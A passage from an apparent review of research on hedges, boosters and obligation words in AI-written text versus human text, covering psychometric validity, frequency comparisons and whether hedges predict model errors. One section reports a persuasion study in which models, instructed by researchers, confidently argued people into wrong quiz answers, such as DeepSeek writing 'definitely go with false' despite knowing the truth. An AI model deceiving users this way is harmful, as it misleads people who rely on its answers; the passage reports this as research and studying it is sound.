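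x_ij = m + k_j(θ_i − m) + b_i + ε_ij

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ_i is respondent i's trait, b_i is that respondent's bias towards one end of the scale, and ε_ij is noise. The keying k_j is +1 for forward items and −1 for reverse items, so the trait pushes the two kinds of item apart while the bias pushes them the same way. Across respondents, the covariance between the forward and reverse averages is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. A negative correlation therefore means that respondents differ mainly in the trait, and a positive one that they differ mainly in bias.

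| Correlation between forward and reverse averages | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 models | +.73 | +.64 | +.81 | +.61 | +.68 |
| 20,993 people | −.73 | −.74 | −.75 | −.69 | −.82 |

If the correlation is ρ, bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variation, which is 81–90% for models and 9–16% for people. Five models gave the same answer to every item, but without them the correlations were still between +.55 and +.74.

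These shares describe differences between models, so they would also be high if post-training had made all the models similar in personality. Such similarity can't fully explain them, because the biases were also larger in absolute terms. The biases were smaller in the ten proprietary models, where they matched the typical person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness but were about twice as large on openness and extraversion.

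The reliability result is the most relevant to word lists. Across the 29 instruments, the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated at −.95 with the internal consistency of a model's answers, compared with −.41 in people. Models had alphas of .85 to .96 on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, which would normally be considered excellent, but this consistency disappeared on balanced instruments.

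Every word on a hedge list adds to the score, as in a questionnaire with no reverse-keyed items. Counting boosters could provide a rough check. If models differ mainly in doubt, those that hedge more should use fewer boosters. If some models simply comment more on their own claims, they should use more of both.

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and moral values, then compared the scores with how the models wrote reference letters, recommended neighbourhoods and advised on dilemmas. The test scores related to one another as theory predicts. For example, sexism correlated with racism at .47, and respect for authority with benevolent sexism at .43. But the scores correlated weakly or negatively with behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism but filled its reference letters for women with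 words about warmth and generosity. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt test items such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger safety training, while a request for a letter does not.

Seventeen models is a small sample for estimating correlations, and each test had only one matching task. Even so, the study shows why a sensible pattern among scores isn't enough to establish transfer.

### Why the analogy is limited

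Unlike a questionnaire, a word count doesn't depend on a model describing itself. Jung and colleagues measured sexist behaviour by counting gender-stereotyped words in the letters. The models' self-descriptions failed to predict that count, but this is not evidence that the count itself failed. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites another project in which the same models answered a questionnaire about values and completed situations in free text. The median correlation between the two was 0.04. If self-description and free text are that loosely connected, bad results for one are weak evidence against the other.

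Measures based on free text have sometimes done better. Lin describes one that inferred models' values from what they wrote and largely recovered the arrangement of values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed for people. Another, based on models' reactions to 5,000 neutral words, correlated above .85 with the sentiment of text they generated. But both of the measures in that correlation are of wording. Reading hedges as doubt is a claim about the model's confidence, and predicting more text would not be enough to support it.

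A warning about stable habits does carry over from the questionnaires to hedging. A habitual preference for "may" can look like doubt, just as a habitual preference for high numbers on a questionnaire can look like a trait.

### New instruments or revalidated ones

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, compare giving human tests to AI with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. It may show a number, but the robot has no pulse. They want researchers to begin with the ways models actually differ and build measures for those. Human tests, they argue, cannot support comparisons with models unless measurement invariance holds. In their notation,

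F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

which means that respondents with the same level y of the attribute ξ should have the same distribution of scores X, whichever group g they belong to. Researchers usually check this by modelling each item as

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

For a hedge count, α would be the number of hedges a writer uses when certain, and λ the number added for each step of doubt. If the same increase in doubt took people from 1 hedge per 100 words to 3 and a model from 4 to 6, λ would be the same but α would differ, so a researcher could compare only the increases in hedging.

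Lin (2026) thinks human instruments can be adapted for use with models. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* recommends keeping a measure's theoretical core, removing wording that only fits humans, tying the items to observable output, and validating the adapted measure again. Stronger claims require more evidence. Before comparing average scores between people and models, researchers must show that item intercepts (α) and loadings (λ) match across the two groups, or meet an equivalent condition for ordered answers.

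Adapting human questionnaires for models can create new problems. Models often refuse these questionnaires or answer them neutrally, so *AIPsychoBench* (2025) uses a light role-playing prompt. This yields more usable answers, but they may reflect the assigned role more than the model.

An instrument designed specifically for language models may also fail to predict their behaviour. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about behaviour typical of AI, including hedging and unrequested disclaimers. The 25 models' answers formed five internally consistent scales, with alphas of at least .93, but scores on these scales had an average correlation of only .09 with human ratings of the models' actual replies. Human constructs can't explain this gap, since the instrument did not use them.

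Contreras also checked word lists against the human ratings. A list of refusal phrases should have correlated positively with how guarded people found a model, but the correlation was −.42, and Contreras set the list aside. A list of disclaimers correlated at .41 with how wordy people found a model, which supported using it as a measure of wordiness but not of doubt.

The two camps disagree less about hedges than their papers' titles suggest, since both require fresh validation on AI text. A revised list of hedges could keep "perhaps" and add phrases such as "I don't have access to". Sühr and colleagues point out that nobody has settled whether a model counts as one respondent or a whole population, or what a representative sample of models would be. These questions matter much more for ranking models by doubt than for checking whether one model hedges more on the answers it gets wrong, because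 the sample in that check consists of answers rather than models.

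## How often models and people use the markers

Many researchers count the same words in human and AI text and compare the rates, which is simpler than checking a marker against a criterion. Hart and colleagues made the fullest comparison for words of obligation, and found that models use them less than people do in every genre they examined.

### Obligation words in paired texts

Hart and colleagues worked mainly with four collections of paired human and AI texts. One large collection pairs short narratives from New York Times articles with versions by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Another large one pairs people's answers to questions about subjects such as medicine, law and finance with ChatGPT's answers. The other two contain 150 pairs each. In one, Reddit users and GPT-4o wrote stories from the same prompts. In the other, American 8th and 10th graders and GPT-4o wrote essays on set subjects,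 including library censorship and the effects of computers.

The main list has the seven positive modals, from "must" to "ought to". A second list has negative forms such as "can't", "cannot" and "shouldn't", though "can't" often expresses inability ("I can't swim") rather than prohibition.

| Genre | Positive, people | Positive, AI | Negative, people | Negative, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News narratives | 13.5 | 9.9 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
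| Answers to questions | 29.2 | 21.8 | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Fiction | 25.7 | 7.6 | 13.4 | 8.0 |
| Student essays | 52.9 | 25.3 | 18.7 | 7.3 |

All rates are per 10,000 words. The essays have the largest absolute gap in positive modals, but the relative gap is wider in fiction, where GPT-4o's rate is 30% of the human rate.

A few long or unusual texts could distort pooled rates, so for the stories and essays Hart and colleagues also fitted a model to the count in each text:

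log(expected count) = log(words) + a + b × AI + u

The variable AI is 1 for the model's text and 0 for the person's. The term u varies by prompt, because some subjects involve more talk of duty than others, and log(words) adjusts for length. The rate ratio, e^b, was 0.48 for the essays (95% interval 0.40 to 0.57), so GPT-4o used about 48 obligation words for every 100 that students used at the same length and on the same prompt. For fiction, the ratio was 0.30 (0.22 to 0.40).

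The difference is real but varies widely between pairs. The student's essay had the higher rate in only 57% of essay pairs, and the Reddit user's story had the higher rate in only 55% of story pairs. Many of the other pairs tied, often at zero, and most of GPT-4o's stories contained none of the seven modals. Much of the gap comes from a minority of people who use obligation words very often.

Models other than GPT-4o also use fewer positive modals than people. Claude Sonnet 4.6, from Anthropic, wrote stories from the same 150 prompts under the same settings and used 9.7 positive modals per 10,000 words, a rate ratio of 0.38 (0.28 to 0.51). Eleven models answering the ELEPHANT benchmark's prompts, which ask for personal advice or a moral judgement, also had lower rates than people, with ratios between 0.23 and 0.66. In documents from Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text,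 people averaged 23.6 and models 14.1, across ten genres and eight mostly older models. But the rate is almost useless for identifying who wrote a particular text, because a randomly chosen human document from this set would have a higher rate than a randomly chosen AI one only about 57% of the time, counting ties as half.

### Which words make up the gap

Hart and colleagues broke the totals down by phrase, averaging the news narratives and the answers to questions.

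| Phrase | People | AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| have to | 5.3 | 1.7 | −3.6 |
| should | 6.1 | 4.6 | −1.5 |
| had to | 1.4 | 0.3 | −1.1 |
| has to | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| need to | 4.4 | 5.3 | +0.9 |
| must | 2.5 | 3.4 | +0.9 |
| can't | 4.9 | 0.9 | −4.0 |
| cannot | 0.7 | 1.2 | +0.5 |

They conclude that models redistribute obligation, moving it from personal forms such as "have to" to formal or procedural ones such as "need to". The figures support this only in part, because the shortfall on the first four phrases adds up to 7.2 per 10,000 words, while the surplus on "need to" and "must" is only 1.8. Avoiding contractions also explains little of the shortfall on "can't", which is 4.0 per 10,000 words, since the surplus on "cannot" is only 0.5. Models mostly leave these meanings out, or express them in ways the lists don't cover.

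The surplus also depends on genre. "Need to" is more common in ChatGPT's answers than in people's (8.7 against 6.4), but in the essays GPT-4o used it 0.3 times per 10,000 words and the students 7.7 times. That phrase accounts for more than a quarter of the essay gap. Hart and colleagues say the surplus of "must" is stable across genres, but in their fiction sample both GPT-4o and Claude used "must" less than people did.

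Models do seem to use "must" often in opinion journalism. Thorold's master's thesis, *Can machines write opinion pieces like humans?* (2025), compared 100 opinion pieces from British newspapers with 100 by GPT-4. The journalists used "will" and "would" more, while GPT-4 used "can", "might" and "must" more and repeatedly placed "we must" towards the end. Because "might" is a typical hedge and "must" is the strongest modal of obligation, no single tendency towards caution or command would predict GPT-4's heavier use of both.

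### Formality as an explanation

Register is the variety of language usual in a setting, such as formal prose or casual chat. Hart and colleagues think models carry the formal register of their training text into genres where people write informally. They use Google Books to represent edited prose. GPT-4o's stories have about as many positive modals as American books of 1979, while the Reddit stories have more than books had at any point in the twentieth century. Hart and colleagues use the year only as a point of comparison and don't suggest that GPT-4o writes like the 1970s.

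Other work also finds that models write formally. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026) cites earlier findings that models favour nouns built from verbs, such as "commitment" in place of "commit", a habit typical of dense informational prose. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) is more useful here because it includes essays that people drafted and models then edited. The edited versions scored higher on LIWC's measure of formal, analytic language, and in one example the edit removed the writer's first-person voice. An edit like that would also remove an "I think", even though the writer had not become more certain.

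Hart and colleagues tested their account, that models follow published prose, against changes in books since 1960. If this is right, models should come closest to people's usage on phrases that have become more common and fall furthest short on those that have declined. The correlation was in the expected direction for negative modals (.26) but in the opposite direction for positive modals (−.31). "Need to" fits the account, since its use in books rose by 620% and models use it freely in answers to questions. But "have to", "had to" and "has to" have also risen in recent decades, and models underuse all three.

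This is weak evidence against the simple version of the account. The positive correlation is based on seven phrases, and a conventional 95% confidence interval would run from about −.86 to .58. Hart and colleagues treat the result as descriptive and concede that register is only part of the explanation.

Comparing genres is a better test of whether the gap exists because models write formal prose everywhere. If that explanation is right, the gap should nearly vanish where people write formally too. New York Times articles are edited prose, yet GPT-4o's rate there was 74% of the human rate, almost the same as the 75% for answers to questions. Quotations in the articles may have raised the human rate somewhat. In the Pangram documents, a human text would score higher than an AI one 61% of the time in creative writing and 59% of the time in scientific writing, but the explanation predicts a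 larger difference between the two genres. Encyclopedia entries do fit the explanation, at 49%, but the figure for reviews is only 52%, even though they are informal.

Hart and colleagues reject the explanation that the shortage comes from models averaging over old books. They argue that "need to" was rare in the middle of the last century, yet models use it at least as often as people do. Models do use it that often in answers to questions, but not in the essays. The researchers also checked whether the shortage was just one of many differences in vocabulary. GPT-4o underused the positive modals more severely than about 96% of the 300 most frequent words in their prompt-matched texts. The gap is therefore unusual among common words, but showing whether it comes from the modals' sense of obligation or their informality would require a comparison with other informal words.

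A measured tone learned in post-training would more easily explain the shortage in news and science, because it would reduce talk of obligation in formal genres too. Comparing the same model before and after post-training could distinguish between the two explanations, but Hart and colleagues did not do this.

### Three counts of hedges

Hedges ought to respond to register too, but the published counts appear to conflict.

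In *Taking a stance*, Jiang and Hyland (2026) compared 145 argumentative essays by British students with 145 by GPT-4 on the same topics. They searched for 140 expressions and checked every hit by hand, leaving out cases such as "may" used for permission. The students used 21.3 hedges and 9.9 boosters per 1,000 words, while GPT-4 used 7.5 hedges and 3.1 boosters.

"Would" accounts for over half of the difference in hedges. It appears 599 times in the students' essays and 18 times in GPT-4's. Many student topics were proposals, and one student describes what would follow "if boxing were to be banned". "Would" marks a hypothetical there, and the student may have no doubt about the consequences. GPT-4 may have had less reason to use the word, because the one prompt that Jiang and Hyland print names only a topic, transport. Without "would", the gap is still large, at 13.6 for students and 7.2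 for GPT-4. GPT-4 used a few hedges more than the students did. It wrote "often" 125 times, while the students wrote it 49 times in slightly more text.

The students are also an unusual comparison group, because they used far more hedges, boosters and other marks of stance than researchers do in their articles. Jiang and Hyland wonder whether the students overused them through inexperience. GPT-4 used fewer than the researchers too, so comparing it with them would show a smaller gap in the same direction.

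The second count comes from short chats in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). People took a quiz while a partner tried to talk them into an answer, which was right on some questions and wrong on others. The partner was a person paid for success, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or a DeepSeek model. The human partners used hedges about 40% more often than the models, relative to the length of what they wrote.

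*Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) seems to find the reverse. The study compared 75 essays by experts, 75 by non-experts and 75 by four recent models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. "Performed hesitancy" appeared 11.4 times per 100 sentences in the models' essays, and 5.7 and 5.8 times in the two human groups.

| Study | Human writers | What the model was told to do | Result for ordinary markers |
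|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and Hyland | British students | Write as an expert, in a persuasive style | Students 21.3 hedges per 1,000 words, GPT-4 7.5 |
| Liu and colleagues | Paid persuaders in a chat | Convince the other person, with no disclaimers | People hedged about 40% more |
| Bakhshi | Expert and non-expert essayists | Take a position and engage honestly with uncertainty | Experts 0.283 per sentence, models 0.242, non-experts 0.182 |

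### Why the counts disagree

Most of the conflict between the findings comes from how Bakhshi defines performed hesitancy. The term covers stock phrases that sound humble without identifying what is uncertain, such as calling a question "deeply nuanced" or saying that the answer depends on one's definitions. Bakhshi puts "may", "probably" and "suggests" in a separate category of "genuine" markers. A model can therefore write half as many ordinary hedges as a person and twice as many remarks about complexity, which would be consistent with both findings.

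The "genuine" category has problems of its own. It includes "clearly" and "certainly", so it measures how often writers comment on the status of a claim, in either direction. A language model did the annotation, and Bakhshi did not check its judgements against human coders. The study also combines the two categories in a ratio:

γ = g / (p + 1)

Here g is the number of genuine markers per sentence and p is the number of performed ones. Adding 1 to p avoids division by zero, but 1 is so much larger than any group's average p that γ is close to g. The models' γ (0.217) falls between that of the experts (0.267) and the non-experts (0.172). Dividing each group's average g by its average p instead gives about five genuine markers per performed one for experts, three for non-experts and two for models, which puts the models last.

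The studies still disagree somewhat on ordinary markers, because Bakhshi's models used more of them than the human non-experts did. The choice of human group alone could explain this. Experts used about 55% more of these markers than non-experts, and the models' rate fell between the two, so the direction of the gap depends on which group the models are compared with. The word lists also matter, because Bakhshi's definition of modal markers lists "might", "may" and "could" but not "would", which accounts for more than half of Jiang and Hyland's difference.

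Prompts are a plausible cause too. The models hedged less than people when researchers told them to be persuasive, and came close to the experts when the prompt asked for honesty about uncertainty. Bakhshi thinks this instruction increased the genuine markers and held down the performed ones. It could just as easily have increased both, since a model told to engage with uncertainty may well respond that the matter is complex.

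But the two studies used different models as well as different prompts. Jiang and Hyland used GPT-4, and Bakhshi's models are at least two years newer. Bakhshi found no significant differences among the four models on the combined measures, though one model contributed only 12 essays. An experiment could isolate the prompt's effect by giving the same models the same topics with and without the sentence about uncertainty.

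Genre explains less than one might expect, because Jiang and Hyland's study and Bakhshi's both used argumentative essays. In other studies, people usually hedge more than models. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* cites a 2023 study by Herbold and colleagues that found more epistemic constructions in human writing, and Hart and colleagues cite one by Yao and Liu in which ChatGPT underused hedges in academic book reviews. In *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings*, the human facilitators also hedged slightly more, but at least half the turns on each side contained no hedge or empathy word. Across these studies, models tend to use fewer ordinary hedges than people, though the size of the gap depends heavily on which words are counted and which people are compared.

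### How a booster list fails

Liu and colleagues also counted boosters and got an inconsistent result. They suspect the word list they used was the cause. It has 15 words from a study of amplifiers in American English, including "so", "right", "too", "much" and "well". These words can intensify, as in "so cold", but people also use them for many other purposes.

In one of the published chats, Claude writes "definitely" three times while persuading someone that the country southeast of Australia is New Zealand. The booster list does not include "definitely", and neither does a separate list of "maximizers" such as "absolutely" and "totally". The booster list does match "right" twice in Claude's messages, in "down and to the right" and "the right answer". A program using these lists would count both as boosters, though neither is one, and miss the three actual boosters.

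Errors like these do not cancel out between groups. Someone typing quickly may begin messages with "so" or "well", and each would count as a booster. Claude scored lower on boosters than people did, but the reason could as easily be fewer casual openings as less emphasis.

The hedge list has a similar weakness because it includes "should". "You should pick Plato" would count as a sign of doubt, while Hart and colleagues would count "should" as a word of obligation. People used "should" more than models in most of Hart and colleagues' comparisons, so some of the 40% difference in hedging may be a difference in how often they give instructions. "Largely" is on both the hedge list and the booster list, so each use raises both scores.

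Checking by hand removes accidental matches, but researchers can still disagree about what a word means. Jiang and Hyland count "think" and "believe" as boosters, though many researchers would call "I think" a hedge. The two words make up 142 of the students' 771 boosters. Jiang and Hyland also count "must", which makes up 37% of GPT-4's boosters.

### From frequency to certainty or respect

Jiang and Hyland's count is good evidence that GPT-4 and students write in different styles, because the difference in frequency is large and the matches are sound. The GPT-4 essays have about a third as many hedges and boosters as the students' essays. They use "I", "me" and "mine" six times in total, while the students use "I" and "me" 250 times. GPT-4 comments less on its own claims and hardly ever presents them as personal opinions.

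Statistical significance alone means little when comparing large samples of human and AI text. *A Linguistic Comparison between Human and ChatGPT-Generated Conversations* (Sandler, Choung and colleagues, 2024) compared about 19,500 human dialogues with as many by ChatGPT and found significant differences in 110 of 118 LIWC categories. With samples that large, a researcher could report a significant difference between models and people in almost any psychological category.

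Style does not show which writer is more certain. Subtracting hedges from boosters gives −11.4 per 1,000 words for the students in Jiang and Hyland's study and −4.4 for GPT-4, which makes GPT-4 look more certain. Dividing hedges by boosters gives 2.2 for the students and 2.4 for GPT-4, which makes GPT-4 look slightly more tentative. The two methods give opposite results because GPT-4 uses fewer hedges and fewer boosters than the students.

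The persuasion experiment shows even more plainly that a model's wording need not match the information it has. On trivia questions, the prompt gave the model the correct answer and then told it which answer to argue for. DeepSeek's model wrote "definitely go with false" because it had been asked to mislead someone about whether Darwin sailed on the Beagle, although its prompt had supplied the answer "true". To learn whether a model's hedges reflect its doubt, researchers have to compare answers by the same model, as Smith and Clark did with their students.

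A shortage of "should" and "have to" doesn't show that models respect people's autonomy either. "Call her today" contains no modal verb and leaves less choice than "you should probably call her". Word lists also don't distinguish who is under the obligation, so in the human story about the mother and daughter, "I have to! I have to, for my own safety!" adds two to the human count. Fiction has the widest relative gap of Hart and colleagues' four genres, and in fiction these words may describe what a character has to do, not what the reader should do.

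## Whether a model's hedges predict its errors

Smith and Clark compared their students' hedges with how sure the students felt. Most tests of hedges in AI text instead compare them with whether the answer was right, because researchers can check that without trusting the model's reports about itself. Correctness is only an indirect measure of doubt, since a model can be confident and wrong. In that case it will leave out the hedge, and its wording will accurately reflect its confidence. But someone deciding whether to rely on an answer mainly needs to know how likely it is to be wrong.

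### Human probabilities for a model's phrases

The most direct test of transfer takes the probabilities that people attach to phrases and applies them to a model's answers. For *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a table of 115 phrases from psychological studies, with an average of 336 human ratings behind each value. It runs from "impossible" at 0 to "definite" at 0.99. They then scored the uncertainty of each answer as

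q = (1/N) × Σ (1 − v_i)

where N is the number of marker phrases in the answer and v_i is the human value of phrase i. They take an average because people who hear several probability phrases in one statement tend to settle on something in the middle.

One published failure illustrates the formula. In reply to a medical exam question about a man with stomach pain and weight loss, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it was "fairly confident" (0.76) of one diagnosis and that an autoimmune attack was "most likely" (0.85) the cause. The score is (0.24 + 0.15)/2, or about 0.2, which is low. The answer was wrong and wasn't one of the four options in the question.

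A single failure proves little, so researchers summarise a score's performance with the AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer receives a more doubtful score than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that right answers tend to be scored as more doubtful than wrong ones.

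Duan and colleagues found an AUROC above chance in 7 of 8 combinations of model and question set when they used the human values. For GPT-4o on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, the phrases did slightly better than two standard measures based on the probabilities of sampled answers. But on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, GPT-4o's AUROC was about 0.41, which means the model tended to sound surer on the problems it got wrong. Reading the phrases as people understand them therefore gives some indication of whether an answer is right, but a user could not rely on it without knowing the model and the subject.

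### What the learned values measure

Duan and colleagues then replaced the human values with ones learned from each model's record of right and wrong answers. Their method, VOCAL, uses 300 questions from each set and looks for the values that make this quantity as small as possible on average:

−z log v̄ − (1 − z) log(1 − v̄)

Here z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and v̄ is the average value of the phrases in the answer. If a phrase always appears alone and 70% of the answers containing it are right, the average loss is smallest when the phrase's value is 0.7. A phrase's learned value is therefore roughly the accuracy of the answers containing it, though the match is less exact when answers contain several phrases.

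The new values raised GPT-4o's AUROC on GSM8K from 0.41 to around 0.6, and the method reached 0.70 on SciQ. Some of the SciQ values are close to the human ones, while others are very different.

| Phrase | People | GPT-4o on SciQ |
|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| sure | 0.830 | 0.839 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |
| almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
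| likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |

The paper's title comes from the gap between the human and learned values for "very likely". The human value describes what people take the phrase to mean, while the learned value, 0.355, describes how often GPT-4o was right when it used the phrase. The learned value does not show that GPT-4o uses "very likely" to express doubt, because an overconfident model could use the phrase in the same sense as people do and still be wrong most of the time.

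The learned values also may not measure accuracy reliably. Taken literally, 0.000 for "likely" means that every answer containing the word was wrong, which could easily happen if there were only one or two. The published tables do not give the number of answers behind each phrase. Eight phrases share the value 0.355, and every value in GPT-4o's table is a multiple of 1/31, rounded to three decimal places (0.355 is 11/31 and 0.839 is 26/31). This pattern is odd for values fitted to hundreds of answers, and suggests that there were very few cases or that the values were later rescaled.

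The tables for GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, are even stranger. On medical exam questions, "likely" has a value of 0.997 and "highly likely" has a value of 0.008. "Not completely confident" has a value of 0.003 on those questions and 0.760 on SciQ. Differences this large are more plausibly due to noise than to what the phrases mean.

VOCAL weakly pulls the values of similar phrases together to try to steady those of rare phrases. It measures similarity by shared three-character sequences, not by meaning. The method therefore treats "likely" and "unlikely" as very similar, because all four sequences in "likely" are among the six in "unlikely", while "likely" and "probable" have none in common.

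Another weakness is that the prompt gave the model the list of phrases, told it to include uncertainty expressions in its answer, and asked it to list the ones it had used. A model following that instruction will include a marker whether or not it has any doubt. The resulting tables also contain words that aren't hedges. "Because" is one of the eight phrases at 0.355, along with "can" and "typically", and GPT-3.5-Turbo's SciQ table includes "over time".

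Such words make the improvement in AUROC hard to interpret. "Over time" might appear mostly in answers about evolution or erosion, and its learned value would reflect how accurately the model answers questions on those subjects. Duan and colleagues found that a table learned from one model also worked on others, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.72. They tested this only on SciQ, so the models could hedge in similar ways or make errors on the same topics.

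### Hedging without being asked

Ordinary users seldom give a chatbot a list of hedges, so in *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) coded the hedges that models produced unprompted. They asked five open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) 142 factual questions, each in a full version and a version with its subject removed. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

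Two of the researchers coded the wording of the answers as "hedged" if it included expressions such as "I think" or "might", "assertive" if it included expressions such as "definitely", and "qualified" if it fell in between. Plain statements counted as "qualified".

The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge, ranging from 60.8% for Google's Gemma 4 to 82.5% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. They did hedge more often on wrong answers (24.7%) than on right ones (11.1%). A difference remained after Sadi and colleagues adjusted for differences in question difficulty and in how often each model hedged (odds ratio 2.45, 95% interval 1.53 to 3.93), so it is unlikely to come only from models hedging on difficult topics.

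These two percentages are enough to work out an AUROC by hand, if "qualified" and "assertive" both count as unhedged. Draw one wrong answer and one right answer at random:

- Only the wrong answer has a hedge in 0.247 × 0.889 = 22.0% of pairs.
- Only the right answer has a hedge in 0.753 × 0.111 = 8.4% of pairs.
- The remaining 69.7% are ties, because both answers have a hedge or neither does.

The AUROC is the share of pairs ranked correctly (0.220) plus half the share tied (0.697), or about 0.57. The shortcut (1 + 0.247 − 0.111)/2 gives the same result. Hedging does not separate the answers well because it leaves about 70% of pairs tied.

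Sadi and colleagues report 0.56 for their three-level code. The extra level didn't help because assertive wording was, if anything, slightly more common in wrong answers, though it appeared in only 2.1% of them.

Hedged answers in this study were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones, so a hedge was still worth noticing. But someone who threw out every hedged answer would be left with many wrong ones.

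Removing a question's subject should have made the models much less confident, and it raised the error rate among attempted answers from 39.1% to 52.0%. But the share of wrong answers containing a hedge rose only from 22.3% to 27.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 27 of 471 attempted answers mentioned the missing information or stated an assumption.

On 33.7% of the incomplete questions, the models instead reacted to the missing subject by asking for clarification or declining to answer. The hedging figures exclude these replies because a request for more information is neither right nor wrong. But these replies also clearly signal doubt, so the AUROC describes only the answers that remained after the models had set aside many of the questions they could not answer. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may also have reduced hedging, because "I think" is easy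 to cut.

### Two readers, one hedge

The two raters at first disagreed a good deal about which answers contained a hedge. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of cases on which the raters agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. The raters' first kappa for wording was 0.498, about halfway. If chance alone would have produced agreement on 70% of answers, this corresponds to agreement on 85%.

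They then re-read their definitions, scored the wording again, and reached a kappa of 1.0 on 359 answers. The increase shows that they had agreed on a rule, but not that the rule identifies doubt. The rule puts "likely" in the "qualified" group with plain statements, so an answer such as "It was likely the Apache" would count as unhedged, although people in Duan and colleagues' table take "likely" to mean about 66%. The 75.3% is therefore the share of wrong answers without a fairly obvious hedge, and a reader who takes "likely" as a warning would find fewer unmarked errors.

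In the same study, both raters agreed closely on which answers were correct (kappa = 0.853), but both had been marking requests for clarification as wrong answers. After an audit before the analysis, the researchers relabeled 247 replies. Raters coding hedges can also agree on a mistake, though a low first kappa is at least a sign that the category is unclear. Researchers who count hedge words with a program don't get this warning, because the program applies the same rule every time.

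### Doubtful questions and doubtful answers

An older study suggests that hedges may mark a type of question better than they mark a mistake. In *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) counted hedge words in answers by Llama 2, a model from 2023. Across five sets of questions, the count separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.53, barely better than guessing.

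They also tried the count on unanswerable questions, such as "What color iPhone did Einstein prefer?" It separated these from similar answerable ones with an AUROC of 0.75. A cut-off that wrongly flagged 10% of the answerable questions caught nearly half of the unanswerable ones.

This pattern fits the idea that models learn to hedge from doubts people expressed in the training text, since people can easily tell that a question about Einstein's taste in phones is unanswerable. Post-training probably contributed too. Tomani and colleagues also tested Llama 2 before its training on human feedback and found an AUROC of 0.69 for unanswerable questions and an average of 0.54 for wrong answers. The feedback training therefore made hedges slightly better at marking unanswerable questions but no better at marking errors.

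Sadi and colleagues' result for much newer models, 0.56, is close to the Llama 2 figure. The similarity is only suggestive, because the two studies used different questions and defined hedges differently, but it is no evidence that hedges in final answers have become a reliable warning of errors.

### The accuracy behind each phrase

Pooling all hedges could hide a few phrases that work well. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, examined phrases one at a time. (They are a different group from the Liu and colleagues who studied persuasion.) They had seven models answer questions from seven sets, covering general knowledge, arithmetic, medicine and law, and told the models to include exactly one marker in each answer. They defined the confidence of a marker W as

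Conf(W) = right answers containing W / all answers containing W

This resembles VOCAL's learned value, but it is a simple proportion and requires no fitting. If "fairly certain" appears in 200 of a model's answers and 150 are right, the phrase is assigned a confidence of 0.75. That figure has to hold for the next batch of questions, but it doesn't have to match how a person would read the phrase.

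Liu, Zong and colleagues found that the markers a model used predicted its accuracy fairly well within one set of questions. The accuracy of answers containing a given marker in one batch predicted the accuracy of such answers in another batch with an average error of 8.2 percentage points. When they applied markers from one set of questions to a different set, the average error was 17.7 points. Asking the models to state their confidence as a percentage instead gave an error of 16.6 points.

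Even the 8.2 is less impressive than it looks. If a model were right 80% of the time whatever phrase it used, each phrase would predict 80% accuracy and the error would be zero, but the phrases wouldn't help a reader tell which answers to trust. The real markers were a little more informative than that, but their accuracies within a question set were close together. A reasonably common marker had an accuracy below 10% in only 4 of the 49 combinations of model and question set, so the models had almost no phrase that reliably marked an answer as probably wrong.

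Across question sets, the accuracy of answers containing a given marker mostly rose and fell with the model's overall accuracy (average correlation 0.76). For example, a model that gets 95% of easy questions and 55% of legal questions right might be right 96% of the time when it says "fairly certain" on an easy question and 57% of the time when it says so on a legal one. A user would learn far more about whether an answer is right from its subject than from the phrase.

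The markers' order by accuracy also changed between sets. If it had stayed the same, with "certain" always more accurate than "probably", the changes in each marker's accuracy would have mattered less. The rank correlation between sets averaged 0.21, and the best model, Qwen2.5-32B, reached 0.37. Sampling error could explain some of this inconsistency, since the accuracy of a marker with only ten uses is uncertain by about 23 points. But the average was still 0.21 among markers with at least 100 uses.

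This result isn't directly comparable with the human evidence, though it looks much worse. In the human studies, people from different countries ranked probability phrases by meaning and put them in nearly the same order, while Liu, Zong and colleagues ranked phrases by how often a model was right when it used them. A person who says "probably" may also be right more often about football than about tax law.

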